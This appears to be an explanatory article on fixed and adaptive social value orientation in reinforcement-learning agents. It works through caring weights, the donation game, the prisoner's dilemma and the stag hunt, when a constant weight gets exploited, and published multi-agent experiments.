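# Fixed and Adaptive Social Value Orientation in Learning Agents

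## What it means for an agent to weigh others' reward

Social value orientation (SVO) is how an individual trades off its own reward against the rewards of others. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people. Researchers in machine learning and robotics have since built it into artificial agents, as a number or an angle in the objective the agent learns to maximise. The number that multiplies another agent's reward is the caring weight, w. A fixed weight is the same for every co-player, whatever that co-player is like or does, while an adaptive weight depends on what the agent infers about each co-player.

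### Learning agents and three games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the mapping from observations to actions, to collect more total reward. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the setting becomes a Markov game. The simplest way to train such a group is to have each agent pursue its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. This works very well in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that it does not guarantee a good outcome in other games.

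Pursuing only one's own reward goes wrong most reliably in social dilemmas, where each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off if all do it. Most of the argument about caring weights relies on three small games. The table gives one player's payoff for each combination of choices. The games are symmetric, so the co-player's payoffs follow from the same rows.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
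|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b > c > 0) | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the donation game, a player may give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. Each player does better by keeping c whatever the other does, yet each gains b − c if both give and nothing if both refuse.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same incentive structure as the donation game, but the effects of cooperating depend on what the co-player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises the co-player's by 3 if the co-player cooperates, and lowers it by 1 and raises the co-player's by 4 if the co-player defects. The donation game's cost and benefit are constant,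 which makes the algebra easier.

In the stag hunt, "cooperate" means hunting a stag, which takes two players, and "defect" means foraging for mushrooms, which pays 2 regardless. Neither player gains by foraging while the other hunts. Both hunting and both foraging are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing their choice alone, so the difficulty is instead reaching the better equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer call a game a generalised stag hunt when the payoff to joint hunting exceeds the payoff to foraging beside a hunter, which is at least the payoff to joint foraging, which exceeds the payoff to hunting alone. A player who believes the other will hunt with probability p does better by hunting only if p is high enough. The threshold is one half with the payoffs in the table, and would be two thirds if a lone hunter lost 2 instead of getting nothing. A player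 below the threshold forages, the partner sees this and becomes more doubtful, and both end up foraging. Caution is enough to produce this outcome, even if neither player is tempted by a gain at the other's expense.

### Orientation in people

Economists usually assume that people maximise their own payoff, but psychologists who study social value orientation (SVO) treat that as one orientation among several. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) lists the common ones: individualistic people maximise their own payoff, competitive people maximise how much more they get than the other person, prosocial people maximise the joint payoff or minimise the difference between the two payoffs, and altruists maximise the other person's payoff.

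To measure orientation, researchers avoid games like the prisoner's dilemma, because a person's choice there mixes what she wants with what she expects the other to do. They ask instead for one-sided allocations. In the slider measure that Murphy and colleagues introduced, a person makes six choices, each along a line of possible splits between herself and an anonymous other. In one of them she picks any amount from 50 to 100 for herself and the other receives 150 minus that amount. The score is an angle:

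SVO = arctan( (mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50) )

Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. Murphy and colleagues gave the slider and two older measures to 56 people over three sessions. Averaged over the measures, about 59% were classified as prosocial and 35% as individualistic, and only a few were competitive or impossible to classify. Slider scores taken a week apart correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for the older ring measure. The score was less strongly related to play, correlating at 0.239 with cooperation among 100 other people who took the test and then played a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma.

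De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) note in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* that the slider rests on the premise that orientation is a stable trait. The chooser knows nothing about the recipient, so the test cannot show whether she would treat a generous partner differently from a greedy one, and its result is the human counterpart of a fixed weight on others' reward.

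*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) starts from interdependence theory, an older idea that connects measured orientations to agents. In this theory, each player transforms a game's payoffs, the "given matrix", according to their own preferences and acts on the result, the "effective matrix". A player in the prisoner's dilemma who adds the other's payoff to her own (w = 1) faces effective payoffs of 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

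A reinforcement learner that trains on transformed rewards does the same thing without changing its learning algorithm. Outcomes are still measured in material payoffs, however. The lone cooperator with w = 1 has an effective payoff of 5 and a material payoff of 0. An agent is exploited when caring about its co-player leaves it with a lower material payoff than a selfish agent would get against the same co-player, while the co-player gets more.

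### One weight in three notations

Papers write the caring weight in three ways. The plainest leaves the agent's own reward alone and adds a multiple of the other's:

own + w × other

Peysakhovich and Lerer split a total weight of one between the two players, and so do Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*:

(1 − λ) × own + λ × other

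Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use an angle, closer to the psychologists' convention:

cos θ × own + sin θ × other

Calderone and Oishi (2024) also use social value orientation in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, but apply it to costs instead of rewards. They trace its first use in robotics to a 2019 study by Schwarting and colleagues, who inferred human drivers' orientations from how they merged and turned left, then used them to plan an autonomous car's path.

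Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change which policy maximises it. Dividing the λ form by 1 − λ, and the angle form by cos θ, turns both into the plain form, which gives

w = λ / (1 − λ) = tan θ

and, in the other direction, λ = w / (1 + w) and θ = arctan w.

| Orientation | w | λ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −1 | none | −45° |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| Mildly caring | 1/4 | 0.2 | 14.0° |
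| Moderately caring | 2/3 | 0.4 | 33.7° |
| Equal weight on both | 1 | 0.5 | 45° |
| Other's reward counts triple | 3 | 0.75 | 71.6° |
| Only the other's reward counts | no finite value | 1 | 90° |

The scales rank agents in the same order but space them differently. A λ of 0.2 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 1, while the matching θ of 14° is less than a sixth of the way from 0° to 90°. A λ between 0 and 1 also can't represent spite, a negative weight on the other's reward, but w and θ can. Papers also use the same letter for different quantities. Peysakhovich and Lerer use α for the share that goes to the partner, while *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the share the agent keeps.

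The forms are equivalent for an agent that always takes the best action, but most learning agents do not. Albarracin and colleagues' agents use a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value times a precision β, so a lower β means noisier choices. Rescaling the objective then has the same effect as rescaling β. At λ = 0.5, own reward is multiplied by one half, so an agent with β = 4 in the λ form makes the same choices as one with β = 2 in the plain form. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, scaling both weights by a constant reproduced, seed for seed, the run with β scaled by the same constant. Two experiments that give others' reward the same relative weight can therefore differ in how randomly their agents behave.

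With more than two players, the designer must define the others' reward. Madhushani and colleagues use the mean reward of all the other players. In a five-player game, an agent at 45° gives the average reward of its four co-players the same weight as its own, so each co-player's reward gets a quarter of that weight. If the designer used the sum, each co-player's reward would get the same weight as the agent's own, and the same angle would describe a much more generous agent.

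Converting an angle to a weight with tan θ also fails for people's scores on the slider. If the options lay on a full circle, a person maximising cos θ × own + sin θ × other would pick the point at exactly θ, and her choices would reveal her weight. But the slider's six lines cover only part of the circle, and the score is an angle calculated from average amounts. A perfect altruist scores 61.39°, whose tangent is about 1.8, although her weight on the other's payoff relative to her own has no finite value. The conversion therefore understates strong altruism.

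### A target instead of a weight

None of the three forms accounts for how evenly rewards are split. At w = 1, six points for the agent and none for the co-player are worth as much as three each. Some people care about the split itself, and the slider has nine extra items to distinguish them from people who only want a large total. Wei and colleagues add a separate fairness coefficient to the weighted sum for the same reason.

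McKee, Gemp and colleagues went further and dropped the weighted sum. Their agent first computes the angle of the rewards that it and the others have actually received:

θ(R) = arctan( mean reward of the others / own reward )

It then earns its own reward minus a penalty for missing a target angle:

U = own − κ × |target angle − θ(R)|

The paper writes w for the penalty strength κ, which sets how heavily the agent is penalized for missing its target. This w is not a weight on others' reward. The target determines which reward distribution the agent seeks. McKee and colleagues chose κ by testing a range of values in populations of agents with a 90° target and keeping the one with the highest collective return. This gave 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other.

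The agent's weight on the co-player's reward changes with the co-player's share. An extra point for the co-player raises the agent's utility while that share is below the target and lowers it once the share is above. The penalty does not depend on the size of the rewards, because one point each and ten points each both give a reward angle of 45°.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart the two designs are. Take an agent with a 45° target and let x stand for the penalty on a 45° miss. Mutual cooperation still pays it 3 and mutual defection 1, because equal rewards hit the target. Defecting alone pays 5 − x. Cooperating alone pays −x, since the co-player's 5 against the agent's 0 makes an angle of 90°, as far from the target as defecting alone. Against a defector, then, this agent always prefers to defect, however large the penalty. With x above 2 and up to 4 its payoffs satisfy Peysakhovich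 and Lerer's inequalities, and the game it faces has become a stag hunt. The agent with a linear 45° weight, by contrast, prefers to cooperate with anyone. (McKee and colleagues applied their formula to rewards smoothed over time in five-player games, so the single round is only an illustration.)

Both designs are called SVO and describe agents by an angle. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) uses the target version for agents at 0° and 45°, whereas Madhushani and colleagues use 45° to mean a linear weight of 1. The weight w equals the tangent of the angle only in the linear design.

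### Senses of "fixed" and "adaptive"

A weight can be called adaptive in several senses. A designer may tune it between training runs. Calderone and Oishi describe work by Toghi and colleagues on cooperating autonomous vehicles in which the mixture of own and others' performance can be adjusted to benefit the group. Selection may change the weight across generations, as agents whose weights bring them more payoff leave more copies. A learning procedure may also adjust it during training to raise the group's total return. In each case the weight has changed over time, but the finished agent can still apply the same weight in every encounter.

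An adaptive weight in the narrow sense depends on the co-player. Agent i has a separate weight for each co-player j,

w_ij = f(what i has inferred about j)

and revises it as the evidence comes in. To tell the two kinds apart, one can take a single trained agent and set it opposite a selfish co-player, then opposite one that returns favours. If its weight is the same in both games, the weight is fixed, however it came about. By this test the target-angle agent is fixed as well, because its target and penalty strength are the same for all comers, even though its choices respond to how the rewards have fallen.

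An agent can adapt its behaviour while the weight it gives others' reward stays fixed. Albarracin and colleagues' agent continually estimates its partner's λ to predict the partner's next move, but its own λ is fixed by design. It can therefore predict exploitation but, as they observe, has no mechanism for withdrawing its cooperation in response. Madhushani and colleagues trained a purely selfish agent (w = 0) against partners of varied orientation, and in some games it learned to act differently with different partners. The best way to earn its own reward depended on the partner, but it still gave the partners' reward no weight.

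Tit-for-tat is an older way of making cooperation conditional, and it needs no weight on others' reward. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. This is the simplest form of reciprocity, but it works only where one action is labelled "cooperate" and another "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that most real dilemmas have no single action that counts as defecting. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, raise the same problem for settings where cooperation and defection extend over time and space. Both papers use reinforcement learning to produce reciprocity where a copying rule doesn't work.

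Cleanup, a game that several of these researchers use, illustrates the problem. Five players collect apples in an orchard, and the apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a nearby river. A player walking away from the river may be shirking, or may be going to fetch an apple after a long stretch of cleaning, so an agent cannot match another player's cooperation by copying a single step.

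A conditional weight applies to rewards, so it doesn't require labelling actions as cooperation or defection. The agent considers how each option would affect the co-player's reward, and gives that effect more or less weight depending on who the co-player is. Unlike tit-for-tat, it also adjusts its help to the stakes. In a donation game, an agent with weight w gives when w × b exceeds c, where b is the partner's gain and c is the agent's own loss. It may therefore do a favour that helps the partner a lot at little loss to itself, and decline one that helps only a little at a large loss. But the agent needs more information than tit-for-tat does, because it has to know or estimate the co-player's rewards and infer how much the co-player cares about it. Behaviour rarely settles how much the co-player cares, since a selfish player who expects cooperation in return and a player who really does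 care may cooperate in exactly the same rounds.

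## When a constant weight is exploited and when it pays

An agent with a fixed weight doesn't need to work out how much its co-player cares, because its weight would stay the same either way. This makes the agent simple to build and easy for partners to predict, but it also lets a co-player keep taking from the agent without giving anything back.

### What counts as exploitation

An agent counts as exploited if it earns less material payoff than a copy of it with w = 0 would earn against the same co-player, and the co-player earns more against the agent than against that selfish copy.

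If a partner always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates anyway earns 0 per round and the partner earns 5. The selfish copy would defect, and both would earn 1. Caring therefore lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per round and raises the partner's by 4. The copy has to learn and plan as the agent does, because looking ahead helps a selfish player against some partners. The condition on the co-player's payoff distinguishes exploitation from waste. In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts beside a partner who always forages earns 0 instead of 2, but the partner earns 2 either way, so the agent's loss is waste.

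This test counts more cases as exploitation than everyday usage does. An agent that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator earns 3 where its selfish copy would earn 5, and the partner gets 3 instead of 0. Both conditions hold, even though the partner hasn't taken advantage of the agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for rational agents that lower an unconditional cooperator's welfare to raise their own. The gap between the two players' payoffs distinguishes these cases, since it is 0 when both cooperate and 5 when only one defects.

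An exploited agent may not have lost anything by its own standards. With w = 1, cooperating with a defector gives it an effective payoff of 5, while defecting would give it 2. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by one point but raises the other agent's by four, and it weights the two equally, so it would make the same choice again.

There are still reasons to count material payoff. Designers may care about nothing else. Peysakhovich and Lerer, for example, give an agent a weight on its partner's reward to raise the agent's own. In an evolving population, agents with higher material payoffs leave more copies. An agent can also lose by its own standard, because the comparison of 5 with 2 takes the co-player's defection as given. If the agent had refused to cooperate until the co-player did, and the co-player had given way, both would earn 3. That outcome is worth 3 + 3w to the agent, whereas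 being exploited is worth 5w. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth more to the agent when w is below 3/2. With w = 1, it is worth 6 rather than 5. An agent with a weight above 3/2 would rather be exploited than cooperate with a cooperator.

### Thresholds in the two dilemmas

In the donation game, an agent gives when w × b exceeds c, so its weight must exceed c/b. This threshold does not depend on the co-player's behaviour, because giving always lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b. If b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, so an agent with w = 0.5 gives to everyone and an agent with w = 0.3 gives to no one.

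Two agents above the threshold earn 2 each. When one of them meets a selfish player, it earns −1 and the selfish player earns 3. Two agents just below the threshold earn nothing, although each cares about the other and both would be better off if both gave. No value of w makes an agent give to other caring agents but not to selfish ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on the co-player's move, so there are two thresholds.

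| Co-player's move | Agent gives up | Co-player gains | Agent cooperates when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 3 | w ≥ 2/3 |
| Defects | 1 | 4 | w ≥ 1/4 |

An agent with a weight below 1/4 always defects, and one with a weight above 2/3 always cooperates. Between the two, the agent cooperates only with defectors. At w = 1/2, for example, its weighted reward against a cooperator is 4.5 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so it defects. Against a defector, the values are 2.5 and 1.5, so it cooperates. This is the opposite of reciprocity, and it follows from caring about the co-player's reward, because a defector gains more from the agent's help than a cooperator does and the agent gives up less by helping it.

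Two agents that both have w = 1/2 each want to do the opposite of what the other does. Their effective payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, one of the games Madhushani and colleagues use. In Chicken, a risky action tempts both players, and the worst outcome comes when both take it. The stable outcomes have one agent cooperating and the other defecting, so two identical agents can end up with raw payoffs of 0 and 5.

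The order of the thresholds depends on the payoffs T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The threshold against a cooperator is (T − R)/(R − S) and the threshold against a defector is (P − S)/(T − P). They are equal when T − R equals P − S, as in the donation game. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3 and mutual defection 2 instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the thresholds would swap to 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector. An agent with w = 1/2 would then cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, which resembles reciprocity. With the original payoffs, the same agent does the opposite.

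### The same game with a target angle

The target-angle agent that McKee and colleagues introduced in 2020 also has constant parameters, but in the original game it always defects against a defector. Its penalty for missing the target is κ times the size of the miss. With a 45° target and a penalty x above 2 for a 45° miss, it also cooperates with a cooperator, because defecting would earn it less than the 3 it gets from cooperating. It therefore makes whichever move it expects from the co-player.

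Because the players move at the same time, the agent has to act on what it expects the co-player to do. If it thinks the co-player will cooperate with probability p, it cooperates when p exceeds (1 + x)/(2x − 1). This threshold is always above one half, at about 0.69 when x = 4.5 and 0.59 when x = 9. Two such agents that both start with p below the threshold will defect, and because their rewards are then equal, both will be on target.

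Whether the published agents would behave like this depends on the unit of the penalty, which McKee and colleagues do not state, though they give most of their angles in degrees. In degrees, a 45° miss gives a penalty of 45κ, so κ has to exceed 2/45, or about 0.044, and the paper's values of 0.2 and 0.1 give penalties of 9 and 4.5. In radians, 45° is π/4, so κ has to exceed 8/π, or about 2.55. The paper's values then give penalties of only 0.16 and 0.08, and the agent would defect on everyone.

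The published angles suggest degrees, but the scale of the rewards suggests radians. An apple gives a reward of 1 in both of the paper's games, so at κ = 0.2 a 45° deviation from the target angle would subtract the equivalent of nine apples in degrees and about a sixth of an apple in radians. Arctangent functions in standard numerical software also return radians. The formula shows that an agent with a fixed parameter need not give unconditionally, but the published settings do not show that these particular agents would reciprocate in a prisoner's dilemma.

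McKee and colleagues dropped the penalty in their 2022 work on how people judge artificial partners. Their appendix still describes θ as a target distribution of reward, but the agent's utility is its own reward × cos θ plus the others' mean reward × sin θ. At 45° this gives the others' mean reward a linear weight of 1 relative to the agent's own, so the newer agent would cooperate with defectors.

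### What a fixed weight costs in repeated play

Albarracin and colleagues measured how much payoff agents lose by using a fixed linear weight. Their agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which agents choose the actions with the lowest expected free energy. In their implementation, this quantity is the negative of the expected payoff, lowered further for actions that should reveal something about the partner. Each round, the agent predicts the partner's move from the history of play, calculates both players' expected payoffs for each of its own two moves, and weights its own by 1 − λ and the partner's by λ. It then picks a move through a softmax rule with precision β = 4. Each pair plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above.

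In the first experiments, both agents had the same λ, and results were averaged over 20 random seeds. The pairs ran with and without a particle filter, a statistical method that estimates the partner's traits from its moves.

| λ of both agents | Equivalent w | Rounds of mutual cooperation, with filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
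| 0.5 | 1 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The one-round thresholds account for most of this. For an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating beats defecting by

5λ − p − 1

in the weighted payoff. Setting this to zero gives λ = 0.2 when p = 0 and λ = 0.4 when p = 1, which are the weights of 1/4 and 2/3 derived above. Now suppose that both agents expect the right value of p and choose through the softmax rule. Then p has to equal 1/(1 + exp(−4(5λ − p − 1))), and squaring the solution gives the rate of mutual cooperation: 25%, 55%, 83% and more than 99% for the four rows of the table. These are close to the simulated figures with the filter on, although the calculation leaves out memory, punishment and any thought of the future. The cooperation in these pairs comes almost entirely from the weight, and repetition adds little.

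Two other sets of runs show how much an agent's expectation about its partner matters. In both, Albarracin and colleagues fixed one partner at λ = 0.7, varied the other agent's λ and left the filter off. The first set produced mutual cooperation on 49.1% of rounds at λ = 0.20 and 72.7% at λ = 0.25, while the second produced 1.8% at λ = 0.2 and 11.7% at λ = 0.3. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. At the same values of λ, the softmax rule gives 50% and 73% for an agent that is sure its partner will defect, and 1.8% and 11.9% for one that is sure its partner will cooperate. The most likely explanation is that the agents in the first set expected defection, which made them more willing to cooperate, as the thresholds predict.

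Albarracin and colleagues then paired unequal agents, with 25 seeds for each pairing. Two agents at λ = 0.6 cooperated with each other on 95% of rounds, and two selfish agents defected on every round. An agent at λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that kept defecting, and earned 4.99 less per round than that partner. (Elsewhere the paper gives the gap as 5.00 and 4.9.) The gap grew steadily with the difference between the agents' λ.

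That figure is the difference between the two players' payoffs, so it overstates how much the agent lost by caring. Two selfish agents earn 1 each per round. The caring agent earned almost nothing, so it lost about 1 per round by caring, and its partner gained about 4. Both conditions for exploitation hold. By its own objective, however, the agent is no worse off than it would be with a partner like itself. A λ of 0.6 is a w of exactly 3/2, the point at which the agent values being exploited and mutual cooperation equally: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3. It values mutual defection at 1.

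### Why better prediction does not withdraw care

In tests by Albarracin and colleagues, an agent at λ = 0.6 kept helping an exploiter even though it forecast the exploiter's moves accurately. With its particle filter switched on, the agent played a series of fixed strategies and cooperated on 97% to 100% of rounds against each. Against a partner that always defected, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.001 (the mean squared error, where 0 is perfect), but it earned 0.00 per round while the partner earned 5.00.

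Their explanation can be set out in steps, with the numbers for this game filled in from their own formula:

1. The agent compares its two moves by (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff, and λ is a constant.
2. Whatever the agent learns about its partner affects this comparison only through p, the probability that the partner will cooperate.
3. Cooperating leads defecting by 5λ − p − 1, and p has to lie between 0 and 1, so learning can shift the lead by at most 1.
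4. At λ = 0.6 the lead is 1 if the partner is certain to cooperate and 2 if the partner is certain to defect.

No forecast can therefore make this agent choose to defect, and a confident forecast of defection doubles the advantage of cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating on evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. The agent here has that evidence, but its λ does not change in response.

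In the simulations, agents with λ = 0 and the filter switched on never cooperated with each other, so forecasting a partner well did not make an agent care about it. Against a caring partner, the filter raised mutual cooperation by at most 5.8 percentage points, at λ = 0.4, where the agent was close to indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Step 2 is open to question because an agent that plans ahead also predicts how its partner will respond to its current move. Albarracin and colleagues also tested this, with an agent at λ = 0.3. Against tit-for-tat, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47.0% to 94.7% of rounds and its payoff from 2.37 to 2.93. Planning made little difference against the other fixed strategies, because the agent's last move hardly affected their predicted responses. Planning ahead gives an agent a reason to withhold cooperation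 only if doing so would lead the partner to cooperate, which cannot happen with a partner that always defects.

The argument also depends on the payoffs. In the variant where mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, an agent with w = 1/2 stops cooperating once it expects defection, even though its weight is fixed. But in any prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose weight is above both thresholds cooperates with everyone, and λ = 0.6 is above both in either version. An agent with a smaller weight may stop cooperating with defectors or with cooperators, depending on the game.

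### How one caring learner can raise its own payoff

A constant weight does much better in games where the co-player has no reason to defect on a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer analysed one such game, the stag hunt. They asked whether a designer who controls only one of two learning agents, and wants that agent to earn as much as possible, should make it care about its partner's reward.

Write H for the payoff to joint hunting, L for hunting alone, F for foraging beside a hunter and M for joint foraging. An agent that gives its partner's reward a share λ of its objective prefers to hunt when it believes that the partner will hunt with a probability above

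p* = [(M − L) − λ(F − L)] / (H + M − L − F)

All the bracketed quantities are positive in a stag hunt, so p* falls as λ rises. With the payoffs used earlier (H = 4, L = 0, F = M = 2), p* = (1 − λ)/2, so the threshold is one half for a selfish agent and one quarter for an agent that weights both rewards equally. The caring agent still risks getting nothing if it hunts alone, but this lowers its objective less because the objective includes the 2 that its partner gets from foraging.

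The change matters because, in the stag hunt, each player's hunting makes the other more confident and each player's foraging makes the other less so. Two players who both start above their thresholds keep hunting, and two who both start below settle into foraging. When one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how quickly each of them learns. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish players both start above their thresholds in 25% of cases and both start below in 25%. If one of them has λ = 0.5 and the other stays selfish, the figures become 37.5% and 12.5%.

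Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the set of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows with either player's λ. They also show that if one player's λ is at least (M − L)/(F − L), hunting is always its best choice and joint hunting is the only stable result. With the payoffs above, this requires λ = 1, which means the agent ignores its own reward. If a forager beside a hunter earned 3 instead of 2, a λ of 2/3 would be enough.

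The caring agent ends up with more material payoff because its partner comes to hunt out of self-interest. Once both are hunting, a selfish partner earns 4 and would earn 2 by leaving. The agent's care matters while the partner is still doubtful, and it does not lower the agent's payoff after that. A selfish copy of the agent in the same position would more often have ended up foraging for 2.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained selfish (λ = 0) and prosocial (λ = 0.5) agents by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. They reported most results in plots rather than tables. In the two-player matrix game, each agent received a reward of 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, while the reward for hunting alone varied. Selfish pairs did poorly. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed joint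 hunting.

With five players, the outcome depended on who played with whom. On a star network, where four agents each play only with the one in the centre, a prosocial agent in the centre greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. When all five played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. The researchers also tested a weak-link game, where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high. Extra effort benefits the others only if it comes from the one player with the lowest effort, so caring about them gives most players no reason to try harder.

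The remaining experiments used games with many steps, where hunting is a whole pattern of behaviour. In Harvest, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives 2 points to both. One prosocial agent helped here, because agents often run into mature plants during random early play, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In a grid version of the stag hunt, a plant gives 1 point and catching the stag together gives each agent 5, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses points. One prosocial agent did little good in this game, because the stag moves towards the nearest agent, which tends to meet it alone in early training and learns to stay away, whatever its λ. Two prosocial agents did better, because each also had a reason to save its partner from meeting the stag alone. Agents also trained for 380,000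 games on a version of Pong where the two players score by keeping a rally going, and caring agents coordinated better there too.

Peysakhovich and Lerer set λ to 0.5 because a higher value can backfire. An agent with λ of 0.5 or less gives up its own reward only when the total rises, while one with λ close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful overall. Mutual care also doesn't guarantee a good result in every game. Calderone and Oishi studied two players who choose continuous quantities, such as the paths of two vehicles, and each put a fixed positive weight on the other's cost. Depending on the cost functions, the equilibrium either stays within limits as the weights change or moves away without bound.

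### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

The stag-hunt result depends on the partner's best reply to cooperation being to cooperate. In the formula, H has to exceed F, so a player whose partner hunts earns more by hunting too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates earns more by defecting. A selfish partner therefore has more reason to defect as it becomes more confident that the agent will cooperate, and the process that leads to joint hunting in the stag hunt leads to the agent being exploited.

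Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that, outside the stag hunt, a prosocial agent may create new equilibria that are worse for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, once w exceeds 1/4, a new equilibrium appears in which the agent cooperates and the selfish partner defects. The prosocial agent does no better against a partner that learns. Albarracin and colleagues' agent at λ = 0.6 fell behind by the same 4.99 per round when its selfish partner used the particle filter to learn about it. The selfish agent that Madhushani and colleagues trained against varied partners learned to tell them apart in the stag hunt and Chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma it settled on a single policy for all of them.

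Peysakhovich and Lerer name two more drawbacks. Adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own makes the learning signal noisier when the agent has little influence over those rewards, which slows learning. And if the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt stag, the agent does better by being selfish, even in a stag hunt.

A constant weight can still raise an agent's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma if the partner's cooperation is conditional. Against tit-for-tat, Albarracin and colleagues' agent at λ = 0.6 earned 2.98 per round, and so did its partner. A selfish copy of the agent that looks only one round ahead would defect throughout, earning 5 once and 1 in nearly every round afterward, an average of about 1.04 over 100 rounds. A selfish copy that planned far enough ahead would also cooperate with tit-for-tat, so the weight would give no advantage over it.

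## Groups of learners with different fixed orientations

In a group, several agents can benefit from the sacrifices of one agent that cares about others' rewards, whereas in a two-player game only one can. Group members that care equally about others can still divide the work that requires sacrifice unevenly. Researchers study these effects by giving each learner an orientation before training and keeping it fixed, with the same orientation for every learner in some groups and a mix in others.

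### Uniform and mixed populations

In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 target-angle agents, which earn their own reward minus a penalty when the split of rewards misses a target. In each episode, five randomly drawn members played together for 1,000 steps. The games were Cleanup, with its orchard and polluted river, and HarvestPatch, where apples grow in separate patches. In HarvestPatch, an apple regrows only while others remain nearby, so a patch is gone for good once someone eats its last apple. Eating that apple gives a reward of 1 immediately, while leaving it brings rewards only later, and only if everyone else leaves it too. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from that of any agent it hits.

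For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target. Four populations had a target of 0°, four had 45° and four had 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the targets from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the average total return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

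| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
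| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

These returns would have to be totals over all 30 agents to match the separately published medians. In that case, the average agent in Cleanup earned about 19 in the uniform 90° populations and about 65 in the mixed 75° ones.

Selfish populations at first fired beams at each other and earned negative returns. They learned to stop, but they never learned to spare the last apples or keep the river clean. The uniform 90° populations earned much more in total, but a few agents collected most of the reward even though all had the same target. An agent with a 90° target prefers the others to have all the reward, but if every agent holds back, nobody collects any apples. McKee and colleagues found that most agents settled into working for the group while a few specialised in taking the apples, against their own preferences.

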